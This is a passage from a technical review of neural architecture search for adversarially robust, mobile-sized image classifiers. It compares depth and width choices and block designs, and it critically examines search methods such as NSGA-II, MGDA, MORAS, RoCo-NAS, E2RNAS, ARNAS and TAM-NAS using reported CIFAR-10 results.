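The table does not show whether the narrow last stage helps at one or four million parameters, because it has no evenly scaled networks of the same size to compare with. Huang, Wang and colleagues did narrow the last stage of some smaller architectures. A DARTS network shrank from 6.6 to 2.5 million parameters, while its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 54.2% to 55.0% and its clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.8%. VGG-11 shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 million parameters and gained 0.5 points of robust accuracy. These gains are within ordinary noise, but the networks lost many parameters without becoming less robust.

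Ou and colleagues found a larger effect in their search for ARNAS. The usual rule, doubling the channels both times the image size is reduced, gave 83.0% clean accuracy and 52.4% accuracy under PGD-20. Keeping the last stage as wide as the middle one gave 85.9% clean accuracy and 55.9% under PGD-20. This supports a narrow last stage at about 4.5 million parameters, although they didn't publish the size of the wider variants.

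Networks with similar parameter counts can differ widely in FLOPs. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared a widened network with a narrow last stage (68.1 million parameters) to a standard network (66.5 million). When both were trained with TRADES, the modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.6 points higher. But Huang, Lu and colleagues list it at 19.1 billion FLOPs and the standard network at 9.6 billion. Moving parameters from the last stage to earlier ones increases computation because earlier stages apply them at more image positions. Some of the gain in robustness may therefore come from the extra computation.

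Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the effect through the Lipschitz constant. They prove an upper bound for networks with random Gaussian weights, in which each layer multiplies the bound by

(√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ₋₁ and hⱼ are the layer's input and output widths and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers raise the bound, and additional layers usually do too. Extra capacity may therefore also let a perturbation grow more on its way through the network.

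The bound cannot explain why the last stage matters more, since narrowing any stage lowers it. In measurements on trained networks, narrowing the last stage made the whole network's output less sensitive to attack, while narrowing the first stage reduced the sensitivity of that stage but not of the whole network. Huang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

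### More layers or wider layers

Huang, Lu and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of FLOPs between depth and width. They trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks in the three stages and 512 with different widths. Robustness depended on where blocks or channels were added, and adding more did not reliably improve it. The best networks had about twice as many blocks in each of the first two stages as in the last, and widths in the proportion 2 : 2.5 : 1.

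These widths are widening factors, multiples of a basic ResNet's 16, 32 and 64 channels. Huang, Lu and colleagues next varied the share

r = total blocks / (total blocks + total widening factors)

Let r be the total number of blocks divided by the sum of that number and the widening factors of all stages. Robust accuracy rose until r reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly, so the researchers recommend a depth-to-width ratio of 7 to 3. WideResNet-28-10 has four blocks and a widening factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so r = 12 / (12 + 30) = 0.29. Their replacement, at nearly the same FLOPs, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so r = 35 / (35 + 15) = 0.70.

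On wide ResNets, they report that this rule alone adds about two points of robust accuracy and halves the parameters. The following CIFAR-10 results combine the rule with their redesigned block and are averaged over three TRADES runs at 8/255.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.20 billion | 84.6% | 51.7% |
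| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.11 billion | 85.5% | 54.4% |

This comparison is better evidence than a match on parameters alone, because the more robust network has fewer parameters and slightly fewer FLOPs. That network is the smallest RobustResNet, so applying the 7:3 ratio to a smaller phone network is an extrapolation.

The 1.07-million-parameter network in the scaling experiment happens to have almost these proportions. It has 15 blocks and widening factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, so r = 0.71. It performed well, but there is no shallower, wider network of the same size to compare it with, so its result doesn't test the rule.

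### Blocks, squeeze-and-excitation and activations

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *RobArch* that earlier studies of components rarely held capacity fixed, which makes it unclear where a gain in robustness comes from. They compared components under fixed parameter budgets and derived 18 design guidelines. Huang, Lu and colleagues tested many similar choices in networks with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters.

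Their result for the inverted bottleneck is the most relevant to phones, because MobileNetV2 consists of these blocks. The inverted bottleneck was not the best block at any size they tested. The basic ResNet block, with two 3 × 3 convolutions, did best in their smaller networks, and an ordinary bottleneck, which narrows the features before its 3 × 3 convolution, did best in the larger ones. Even their smaller networks were many times larger than MobileNetV2, so the result supports adding other blocks to a mobile search space and testing them, but not excluding the inverted bottleneck.

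They also measured how much each part of their new block adds, using networks of about 265 million parameters and 39 billion FLOPs. The basic block had 56.8% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, and the bottleneck block had 57.5%. Splitting the channels into groups that pass their results from one to the next raised this to 59.5%. A modified form of squeeze-and-excitation added another percentage point.

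Squeeze-and-excitation averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small network to get one multiplier between 0 and 1 per channel, and scales the channels by these multipliers. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet use it because it raises clean accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard form reduced robustness in their adversarially trained ResNets, and they suspect that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too much. Their version adds the unscaled features back, so a channel x with multiplier s becomes x + s·x = (1 + s)·x. This prevents the network from switching a channel off, and their version improved robustness at all the sizes they tested.

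Existing mobile networks show no clear sign of the same harm. In Awad and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, MobileNetV3-Large, which has squeeze-and-excitation, was within 0.2 points of MobileNetV2, which lacks it. EfficientNet-B0, which also has it, was well ahead of both. These networks differ in many other ways, so settling the question would require training the same small network with each version.

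The effect of the activation function, the non-linear step before or after a convolution, on robustness depends on how the network is trained. ReLU, the usual choice, sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, while SiLU, GELU and Softplus are smooth. Several earlier studies had found smooth functions more robust. Huang, Lu and colleagues found no advantage over ReLU in most cases after 100 epochs of training, but SiLU was better with 400 epochs and averaged weights. Smooth functions also required excluding the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A search that compares activations under one short training schedule could therefore choose the wrong one for the final network.

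### Evolving robustness without adversarial training

All these studies used adversarial training, so they measured how well an architecture responds to it. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) instead looked for architectures that resist attacks after ordinary training. Skipping adversarial training during the search reduces computation and, they argue, makes the architecture's own contribution to robustness easier to see.

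Their search started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search for clean accuracy. In each of 100 generations, it created four altered networks, trained them for 10 to 30 minutes each and kept the best. The mutations could add, copy or remove layers, change connections and alter the training settings. After a warm-up on clean accuracy alone, the fitness of a candidate was

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A), with β = 4

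where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM at 8/255. Valentim and colleagues used FGSM because stronger attacks would have reduced nearly every candidate to zero and left the search nothing to select on.

With β = 4, the fitness score gives clean accuracy (C) more weight than adversarial accuracy (A). The best candidate had C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, for a fitness of 0.798. Raising C by five percentage points would have added 0.039 to its fitness, while raising A by ten would have added only 0.027.

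Valentim and colleagues then trained this candidate and NSGA-Net ten times each with ordinary training and ten times each with seven-step PGD training. Their published scores under attack count only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. The table converts these scores to shares of the whole test set. All attacks are at 8/255.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
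|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | 3.37 million | ordinary | 95.6% | 38.0% | 0.0% | not reported |
| NERO-Net | 26.72 million | ordinary | 93.5% | 44.8% | 0.1% | not reported |
| NSGA-Net | 3.37 million | adversarial | 84.9% | 55.1% | 43.1% | 40.0% |
| NERO-Net | 26.72 million | adversarial | 84.1% | 50.5% | 37.6% | 34.0% |

The search raised the score under FGSM after ordinary training, which is what its fitness measure rewarded. PGD-20 still broke both the starting network and the evolved one almost completely. After adversarial training, the evolved network was six points less robust under AutoAttack than the starting network, although it had eight times as many parameters. Robustness to FGSM before adversarial training was therefore a poor guide to robustness afterwards, at least for this pair.

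Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed more data, more time or different training settings. They also tested perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. After adversarial training, the evolved network correctly classified about 60% of these test images under the two main attacks of AutoAttack, compared with 52% for NSGA-Net. The fitness measure did not include network size, so it did not reward keeping the network mobile-sized.

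NSGA-Net is mobile-sized and has nearly the same number of parameters as DARTS. Ou and colleagues trained DARTS with a similar recipe and measured 46.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.8 points more than NSGA-Net, at almost the same clean accuracy. The two results come from different groups, which used different batch sizes and software, so the architecture may account for only part of the gap.

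## Searching for several objectives at once

Valentim and colleagues combined clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in one fitness score, so they had to decide before the search how much of one to give up for the other. A multi-objective search keeps clean error, robust error and size as separate numbers and returns a set of networks for an engineer to choose from. Using errors instead of accuracies is convenient because the search then minimises every objective.

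### Dominance and the Pareto front

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A network with 15% clean error, 50% robust error and 2 million parameters dominates one with 17%, 52% and 3 million. If the second had only 1 million parameters, neither would dominate, because the second would be smaller but less accurate. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

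A simpler approach is to add up the objectives with fixed weights and look for the network with the lowest total, but this can miss useful compromises. Suppose three networks of the same size have the following errors.

| Network | Clean error | Robust error | Total with weight w on clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 70 − 60w |
| B | 21% | 60% | 60 − 39w |
| C | 30% | 40% | 40 − 10w |

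None of A, B and C dominates another. Each total weights clean error by w and robust error by 1 − w. B beats A only when w is below 0.48 and beats C only when w is above 0.69, so B never has the lowest total. C has the lowest total when w is below 0.6, and A has it when w is above 0.6.

B lies above the straight line from A to C on a graph of robust error against clean error. At B's clean error of 21%, the line is at 53.5% robust error. A weighted sum never selects a network above the line between two others.

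B may still be the best choice. If a product's clean error must not exceed 25%, C is unusable, and B's robust error is ten points lower than A's. A device could also store both A and C and pick one at random for each image, with a 55% chance of picking C. Its clean error would average 21% and its robust error 53.5%, but it would need storage for two networks.

### One generation of NSGA-II

Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm based on sorting by dominance, in 2000. It keeps a population of fixed size and is designed to spread it along the whole front. In the example generation below, the four parents are A, B and C from above and a new network, D, with 25% clean error and 65% robust error.

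1. Select parents. Draw two networks at random and keep the better one, then do the same for its partner. "Better" means on a better front or, within the same front, in a less crowded part of it.
2. Cross them over. Each network is a list of design choices. If the four layers of B have filter sizes 3, 3, 5 and 7, and those of C have 5, 3, 3 and 3, joining the first half of B to the second half of C gives 3, 3, 3, 3.
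3. Mutate the child by changing each choice with a small probability. Changing the second filter gives 3, 5, 3, 3.
4. Repeat until there are four children, then train each one and measure its errors. This takes nearly all the computing time.
5. Merge parents and children, and sort them into fronts. The first front contains every network that no other dominates. Remove these, and the networks that are now undominated form the second front, and so on.
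6. Fill the four places in the next generation front by front. If a front has too many members for the remaining places, keep the least crowded ones.

Suppose the children are E, F, G and H, with the errors below.

| Network | Clean error | Robust error | Front | Crowding distance | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 1 | infinite | yes |
| E | 14% | 66% | 1 | 0.88 | no |
| B | 21% | 60% | 1 | 1.23 | yes |
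| G | 28% | 50% | 1 | 1.12 | yes |
| C | 30% | 40% | 1 | infinite | yes |
| F | 16% | 72% | 2 | not needed | no |
| D | 25% | 65% | 2 | not needed | no |
| H | 32% | 45% | 2 | not needed | no |

The first front has five networks for four places, so one is dropped based on crowding distance. To calculate a network's crowding distance, take the gap between its two neighbours on the front for each objective, divide it by the range of the whole front, and add up the results. E lies between A and B, so its distance is (21 − 10)/20 + (70 − 60)/30 = 0.88. The two ends of the front get an infinite distance so that they are always kept. E has the smallest distance and is dropped, while B, which no weighted sum would have selected, is kept.

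Size can be a third objective. B dominates D on the two errors, but if D had 1 million parameters and B had 2 million, D would move to the first front. Barring exact ties, an extra objective can only add networks to the first front. With many objectives, most of the population can end up there, and selection then depends mainly on crowding distance, which measures how different a network is from its neighbours, not how good it is.

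Hypervolume summarises a whole front in one number. It is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every network on the front, or the volume if there are three objectives. With a reference point of 40% clean error and 80% robust error, the front of A, B and C covers three strips:

- from 10% to 21% clean error, A covers 11 × (80 − 70) = 110;
- from 21% to 30%, B covers 9 × (80 − 60) = 180;
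- from 30% to 40%, C covers 10 × (80 − 40) = 400.

The total is 690, or 600 without B. Hypervolumes are comparable only if they are measured from the same reference point. If a search stores every undominated network it finds, the hypervolume of the stored networks cannot fall, even if the search picks candidates at random. A rising curve therefore does not show that the search method works well.

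### MORAS: one attack per candidate

*Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and Jin, 2021) uses NSGA-II to look for networks that resist several attacks. The method, MORAS, has two objectives, clean error and a robustness score, and does not limit or minimise network size.

The search tests each candidate against one attack drawn at random from five. Four are white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255: FGSM, FGSM from a random starting point, seven-step PGD, and BIM, which is PGD without the random start. The fifth uses FGSM images computed on another network, VGG-19, with a budget of 0.007, slightly less than 2/255.

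Some of these attacks are much stronger than others, so a candidate's raw error would depend mostly on the draw. Liu and Jin therefore attacked 18 hand-designed networks first and scored each candidate relative to them:

robustness score = (e − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here e is the candidate's error under attack i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the 18 networks' errors under the same attack. If those errors average 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate with 56% error scores −1.

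The search ran for 50 generations with a population of 30. Each candidate trained for 15 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using single-step adversarial training, and was scored on 2,000 other images. With only 2,000 images, an error rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points. A lucky score can also persist, because the algorithm scores each network only when it is created.

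Liu and Jin tested each candidate on one randomly chosen attack to save time, but the saving seems small. Training one candidate takes about 10,000 × 15 × 2 = 300,000 gradient computations. Running all the white-box attacks on the validation images would take 2,000 × 16 = 32,000, and the VGG-19 images can be reused. Testing every candidate on all five attacks would therefore have added less than a tenth to the computation, and no candidate's score would have depended on which attack was chosen for it.

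The CIFAR-10 search ended with four undominated networks. Liu and Jin trained them on the full training set for 30 epochs, along with networks from two comparison searches. The table numbers the MORAS networks by their robustness score in the search, from best to worst.

| Search | Clean accuracy | PGD-7 accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MORAS, network 1 | 83.9% | 37.7% |
| MORAS, network 2 | 83.3% | 36.2% |
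| MORAS, network 3 | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| MORAS, network 4 | 84.2% | 38.3% |
| Clean error and FGSM error, best of three | 83.3% | 37.9% |
| Clean error only | 83.6% | 37.0% |

The robustness ranking from the search did not hold after full training. Networks 3 and 4 had the worst robustness scores of the four in the search but ended up the most robust, and network 3 dominates networks 1 and 2. On CIFAR-100, the network with the worst robustness score in the search had the highest clean accuracy (60.0%) and the highest PGD-7 accuracy (16.4%) after full training.

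Network 3 was 2.7 points more robust than the network from the clean-only search, but it is the best of four networks as judged on the test images. On average, the four beat the clean-only network by 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 1.0 point in accuracy under PGD-7.

The lead was much larger after a longer training run of 200 epochs. The best MORAS network had 82.8% clean accuracy and 58.4% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 83.5% and 48.4% for a PreActResNet-18 trained the same way. However, the attack results are inconsistent. Liu and Jin list the same budget, step size and number of steps for BIM and PGD, yet the PreActResNet-18 had 67.9% accuracy under BIM and 48.5% under seven-step PGD. Its accuracy under FGSM was 55.5%, so seven steps of BIM appeared to do less damage than the single step of FGSM. At least one attack probably did not run as described.

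Liu and Jin did not test with AutoAttack, which might have settled whether the ten-point lead is real, so the lead still needs an independent test. They also did not publish parameter counts, so the lead does not show what a mobile-sized network can achieve.

### RoCo-NAS: stored adversarial examples

Generating attacks for every candidate network takes time, so a search can instead test every candidate on the same stored set of adversarial images. *RoCo-NAS* (Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues, 2021) did this with 9,791 images. Its search minimised clean error, error on the stored images and FLOPs, using NSGA with a population of 40 for 20 generations. None of the training used adversarial images.

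Each stored image had fooled an existing network (DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet or VGG-16). About two thirds came from attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, and the rest from attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

Such images can make a new network look more robust than it is, because the attacker designed them to fool a different network. The linear model from the start of the report shows how large this effect can be. With 1,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.31 if every change follows the sign of its weight. If the attacker instead uses another model's weights, and their signs match for only 600 inputs, the changes to the other 400 move the score in the wrong direction. They cancel the effect of 400 correct changes, so the score shifts by only 0.06. A white-box attacker would compute new changes from the model's own weights and get the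 full 0.31.

Using the same images throughout a search makes the problem worse, because selection over hundreds of candidates can favour networks whose weaknesses merely differ from those of the four original networks.

Geraeinejad and colleagues compared the lightest network on their RoCo-NAS front with the lightest from a search that minimized only clean error and FLOPs. The RoCo-NAS network had 95.8% clean accuracy and 82.2% accuracy on the stored images, compared with 92.8% and 75.8% for the other. But the leading RoCo-NAS networks were up to eight times as large as those from the simpler search, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the robustness objective.

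They also compared two networks of similar size under attacks computed directly on each network.

| Search | Parameters | FLOPs | PGD accuracy | Carlini–Wagner accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error and FLOPs | 3.27 million | 34.2 million | 51.0% | 26.6% |
| RoCo-NAS | 3.13 million | 32.2 million | 56.6% | 33.8% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The RoCo-NAS network was more robust with slightly fewer parameters and FLOPs, which is better evidence that its architecture helped. However, this is only one pair of networks, and Geraeinejad and colleagues do not state the PGD budget for this comparison. They describe the PGD attack in a related comparison as a weak variant. NSGA-Net, whose search method they adapted, had 0.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 after ordinary training, so their claim to have found "inherently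 robust" networks probably holds only for weak attacks.

### Searching by gradient descent

Evolutionary searches have to train hundreds of networks. Geraeinejad and colleagues report that theirs took about 9.5 days on one graphics processor. Differentiable search instead trains the candidate operations together in one large network, and usually takes less than a day. By 2022 it had become the most common way to search for robust architectures, according to *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022).

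Most of these methods build on DARTS, a search for clean accuracy. Every connection in a DARTS cell runs all the candidate operations at once and outputs a weighted average:

output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

The scores α are trainable numbers, one for each operation o on each connection. If three operations have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their mixing weights p are 58%, 21% and 21%. A small change in a score changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture as well as the ordinary weights θ. The search alternates between two steps.

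1. Take a batch of training images and adjust θ to lower the loss, with α fixed.
2. Take a batch of validation images and adjust α to lower the loss on those.

DARTS chooses operations using images that were not used to train the weights, which avoids favouring operations that merely help the network memorise its training data. In principle, it should retrain the weights θ to their optimum every time the architecture parameters α change. This would take far too long, so DARTS estimates the effect of retraining from a single gradient step on θ.

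At the end, the algorithm keeps the operation with the largest mixing weight on each connection and trains the resulting network from scratch. This network can behave quite differently from the mixture, because an operation chosen with a weight of 40% received that weight while the other operations supplied 60% of the output.

A parameter count is normally a whole number with no gradient, but averaging the operations' counts using the mixing weights can give a smooth value. Suppose the three operations above have 3,000, 1,500 and 0 parameters. The expected count for that connection is 0.58 × 3,000 + 0.21 × 1,500, or about 2,050, and lowering the first operation's score reduces it.

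### A step that lowers both objectives

With two objectives, gradient descent has two gradients, g₁ and g₂, which may point in different directions. A fixed weighted sum can then lower one objective while raising the other. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) recalculates the weights at every step. It takes the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the two gradients:

d = γ·g₁ + (1 − γ)·g₂, with γ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|²

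If the formula gives a γ below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1, respectively. It then moves the architecture scores a small step in the direction −d.

For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 2), the difference g₂ − g₁ is (−1, 2). Its product with g₂ is 4 and its squared length is 5, so γ = 0.8 and

d = 0.8 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 2) = (0.8, 0.4)

The dot product of d with each gradient is 0.8, so a small step lowers both objectives at the same rate. Equal weights would give (0.5, 1), which also lowers both objectives but lowers the second four times as fast as the first.

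The difference matters more when the objectives conflict. For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1), equal weights give the vector (−0.5, 0.5), and a step against it raises the first objective. MGDA gives γ = 0.7 and d = (0.1, 0.3), and a step against d lowers both objectives, though slowly. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, d is zero and the algorithm stops, because no small step can improve one objective without worsening the other.

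MGDA can stop at a compromise like network B, which a weighted sum cannot select. But each MGDA run produces only one architecture, whereas NSGA-II returns a whole front. MGDA's result also depends on the scale of the objectives, since multiplying one by ten changes its gradient and therefore the direction of the step.

### E2RNAS: accuracy and parameter count

In *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Yue, Lin and colleagues (2020) chose architectures by applying MGDA to clean validation loss and expected parameter count. Robust error is not an objective in their method, E2RNAS. Robustness enters only indirectly, because E2RNAS trains the shared weights θ on adversarial images from a single-step attack at 2/255.

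The size objective does not reward shrinking a network below 1 million parameters. Without this limit, the search filled the cells with parameter-free operations such as pooling, and the resulting network had only 91.7% clean accuracy.

Yue and colleagues then trained the chosen architecture at several widths for 600 epochs, apparently without adversarial images, and compared it with DARTS networks of similar size. PC-DARTS is a faster version of DARTS, and both search only for clean accuracy.

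| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | 3.64 million | 97.4% | 9.5% |
| DARTS | 3.35 million | 97.4% | 6.6% |
| E2RNAS | 3.38 million | 96.4% | 10.2% |
| DARTS | 2.06 million | 97.3% | 5.4% |
| E2RNAS | 2.10 million | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| DARTS | 1.08 million | 96.9% | 3.9% |
| E2RNAS | 1.04 million | 95.1% | 7.8% |
| DARTS | 0.42 million | 96.9% | 3.1% |
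| E2RNAS | 0.45 million | 94.0% | 6.8% |

At every size, E2RNAS was about four points more accurate than DARTS under attack and one to three points less accurate on clean images. All these networks are fragile, misclassifying about 90% or more of images under attacks with a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. PC-DARTS came within a point of the largest E2RNAS network under attack and was a point more accurate on clean images, although its search had no robustness or size objective.

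The attack's step size of 5/255 may also have weakened it. A budget of 2/255 gives each pixel a range of only 4/255, so every step with a non-zero gradient moved the pixel to one end of that range, never to a value in between.

When Yue and colleagues replaced MGDA with equal weights, the search produced a network of the same size, 2.1 million parameters, with 94.5% clean accuracy and 8.1% accuracy under PGD-10. MGDA therefore improved clean accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy under PGD-10 by 1.5. Removing adversarial training from the search instead gave 97.2% and 8.9% at nearly the same size. Adversarial training in the search thus added only 0.7 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4, so most of the lead over DARTS must come from something else.

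Results on SVHN, the house-number dataset, are a reason for caution about differences of this size. At 2/255, two E2RNAS networks with the same architecture and only slightly different widths had robust accuracies of 44.2% (3.4 million parameters) and 53.8% (2.9 million).

### ARNAS: clean and adversarial loss

ARNAS had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the earlier comparison of small searched networks. Its search applies MGDA directly to clean and adversarial validation loss. Ou and colleagues wanted to avoid the fixed weights that earlier methods used when adding a robustness penalty to the clean loss. RACL, for example, penalises a large Lipschitz constant, and AdvRush penalises a loss that curves sharply around the input.

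The method still has a fixed weight, however, because Ou and colleagues multiply the adversarial loss by 0.1 before they apply MGDA. As long as γ lies between 0 and 1, each step lowers the two scaled objectives at the same rate, so the unscaled adversarial loss falls ten times as fast as the clean loss. Changing the 0.1 would change this ratio and perhaps the final architecture.

ARNAS also uses a different search space from DARTS, which repeats one cell design through most of the network. ARNAS has separate designs for the early and late parts, which Ou and colleagues call accurate and robust cells. They ran the search four times and examined the ten best architectures from each run. The accurate cells mostly used separable convolutions, while the robust cells mostly used dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area.

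The final network, with 4.5 million parameters, had 85.9% clean accuracy and 55.9% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Searching in the usual space, with one cell design and a last stage twice as wide as the middle one, gave 83.2% and 51.8%. The results from the new space were 2.8 and 4.1 points higher, but it also allows networks with many more FLOPs for the same number of parameters.

Within the new space, replacing MGDA with a fixed weighted sum lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 85.0% and also lowered robust accuracy. Ou and colleagues give one result for each method, so the 0.9-point gap in clean accuracy could partly reflect differences between runs. Moving the robust cells from the end of the network to the beginning had a much larger effect, lowering clean accuracy by 4.2 points and PGD-20 accuracy by 3.4.

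Size is not an objective in ARNAS. Ou and colleagues chose the number of channels themselves to keep the parameter count close to those of competing networks, so the search could not trade size for accuracy.

### LRNAS: choosing components under a size limit

*LRNAS* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a differentiable search to estimate how much each component of the search space contributes to the network, then greedily adds beneficial components while keeping the network small. Because the size requirement applies during this selection, the method doesn't need to convert parameter counts into points of accuracy.

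Greedy selection can miss the best combination of components. Suppose there is room for 1 million parameters. Component X contributes 6 units and uses 0.6 million parameters, while Y and Z each contribute 5 units and use 0.5 million. A greedy procedure, which always adds the component with the largest contribution, picks X first and then has no room for Y or Z. It ends with 6 units, although Y and Z together would have given 10. Ranking by contribution per parameter would not help, since all three have the same ratio. Contributions also may not be additive, because a convolution that helps on its own may add little next to a similar one.

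Feng and colleagues report that their small networks are both more accurate and more robust than those of competing methods, and that tests of each part of LRNAS support its inclusion. *TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also selects for robustness and compactness, but scores candidates without training them, which reduces the search to 0.02 days on one graphics processor.

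## TAM-NAS, a full search at about two million parameters

TAM-NAS makes parameter count a third search objective, alongside clean error and error under PGD. MORAS leaves network size out of its objectives, and in ARNAS the researchers set it by hand. Xie, Wang and colleagues presented TAM-NAS in *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search*, a 2021 preprint with a journal version published in 2023. This is early work, and it includes no AutoAttack results.

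Xie and colleagues describe tiny networks as having 10,000 to 2 million parameters, but all the networks found by search in their results have between 1.7 and 2.2 million. They train a supernet on adversarial images, search it with NSGA-II and retrain the best subnets. They then build a new network from features that the best subnets share.

### The supernet and its 22 blocks

The supernet follows the outline of ShuffleNetV2, adapted to 32 × 32 images. It has an initial convolution and then 16 block positions: four with 48 channels, eight with 96 and four with 192. The first block in each group halves the height and width, so the three groups produce feature maps of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4. Each position can hold any of 22 blocks at any of ten widths, with a few exceptions, which gives more than 10³⁵ possible networks.

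| Type of block | Options | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6 | A ShuffleNetV2 block, or a variant with more depthwise convolutions, with 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 filters |
| Mixed | 12 | One of the six tiny blocks plus one of two forms of non-local attention |
| Robust | 4 | One of the two forms of non-local attention, with or without batch normalisation |

Non-local attention computes a weighted average over the whole feature map for every position i:

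yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g(xⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · xₖ)

Here xᵢ is the list of channel values at position i, and g is a 1 × 1 convolution. This is the Gaussian form, which gives larger weights to positions with similar features. The embedded Gaussian form passes the features through two more 1 × 1 convolutions before comparing them.

The idea comes from image denoising. If 16 positions have the same underlying features and independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise to a quarter. But an adversarial perturbation is not independent noise, and a white-box attacker can take the averaging into account. In their RobNet study, Guo, Yang and colleagues added denoising blocks to two adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255 rose only from 45.1% to 45.8% in ResNet-18 and from 49.2% to 50.0% in RobNet-large. RobNet-large's accuracy on clean images rose much more,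 from 78.6% to 84.0%.

All 22 blocks contain squeeze-and-excitation, so the search cannot show whether it helps. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that its standard form reduced robustness in larger networks.

The ten widths are ratios from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. They change only the number of channels inside a block. The block's input and output widths stay fixed, so neighbouring blocks always fit together.

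### Training one set of weights for many subnets

TAM-NAS closely resembles the method in *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which searches for networks with high ordinary accuracy. Their supernet also uses ShuffleNetV2 blocks. At each training step, they update only the weights of one randomly chosen subnet. Subnets with the same block in the same place share that block's weights. To share weights between widths, the supernet stores each layer at its maximum width. If the standard width is 100 channels and the maximum is 200, a subnet at 0.6 times the standard width uses the first 60.

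After this training, the search scores each subnet with weights copied from the supernet, known as inherited weights.

Xie and colleagues train the supernet in two phases.

1. For 500 epochs, they vary only the type of block. Every 20 epochs, they draw a new random subnet with between 1.82 and 2.38 million parameters and train it.
2. For another 500 epochs, they vary both blocks and widths, with a size range of 1.61 to 2.37 million. They begin with the ratios 1.8 and 2.0 and add a narrower one about every 20 epochs.

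The first phase is a warm-up, because the supernet had trouble converging when they varied both from the start.

Switching to a new subnet every 20 epochs means training only 50 subnets in 1,000 epochs. If each of the 22 blocks is equally likely to be chosen, a given block appears in a given place about twice on average, and the chance that it never appears there is (21/22)⁵⁰, or about 10%. So roughly two of the 22 blocks in each place could still have their initial random weights when the search begins. Any subnet that uses one of them would score badly, even if its architecture is good. The size limits and other restrictions change these numbers somewhat.

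Guo, Zhang and colleagues draw a new subnet for every batch. With TAM-NAS's batches of 512 images, this would have meant drawing about 98,000 subnets over 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. FairNAS, described in *SCARLET-NAS* (2019), goes further and trains every candidate block once in each step.

Training uses the TRADES loss with a weight of 1, and YOPO reduces the computation needed for the attack. The default attack budget is 8/255. One epoch takes 2.5 minutes on a V100 graphics processor, so training the supernet takes about 42 hours. A weight of 1 puts relatively little emphasis on robustness. A moderately higher weight might make TAM-NAS networks more robust, as it did for ResNet-18 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

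### Searching with inherited weights

NSGA-II starts with 50 subnets and creates 50 more in each of 20 generations, so it scores about 1,000 altogether. Mutation changes each block or width with a probability of 10%. The algorithm chooses each parent by taking the best of ten randomly drawn subnets, which favours the leading subnets more strongly than drawing the usual two would.

Scoring a subnet takes only a test on clean images and a PGD attack. At the supernet's training speed, training one subnet for 100 epochs would take about four hours, so training all 1,000 would take almost six months on one processor. Weight sharing replaces this separate training with 42 hours of training for the supernet.

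Xie and colleagues report that the hypervolume usually stopped growing at about the 18th generation. This suggests that the search ran long enough, judged by the scores it used, but those scores may not be accurate. The journal version describes the clean objective as accuracy on the training images, which could favour subnets that have memorised them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues scored their subnets on held-out images instead.

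Guo, Zhang and colleagues also recalculate the batch-normalisation statistics before scoring a subnet. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages collected during training, and because training switches between many subnets, those averages do not fit any one of them. Xie and colleagues describe copying the weights but do not mention recalculating the statistics.

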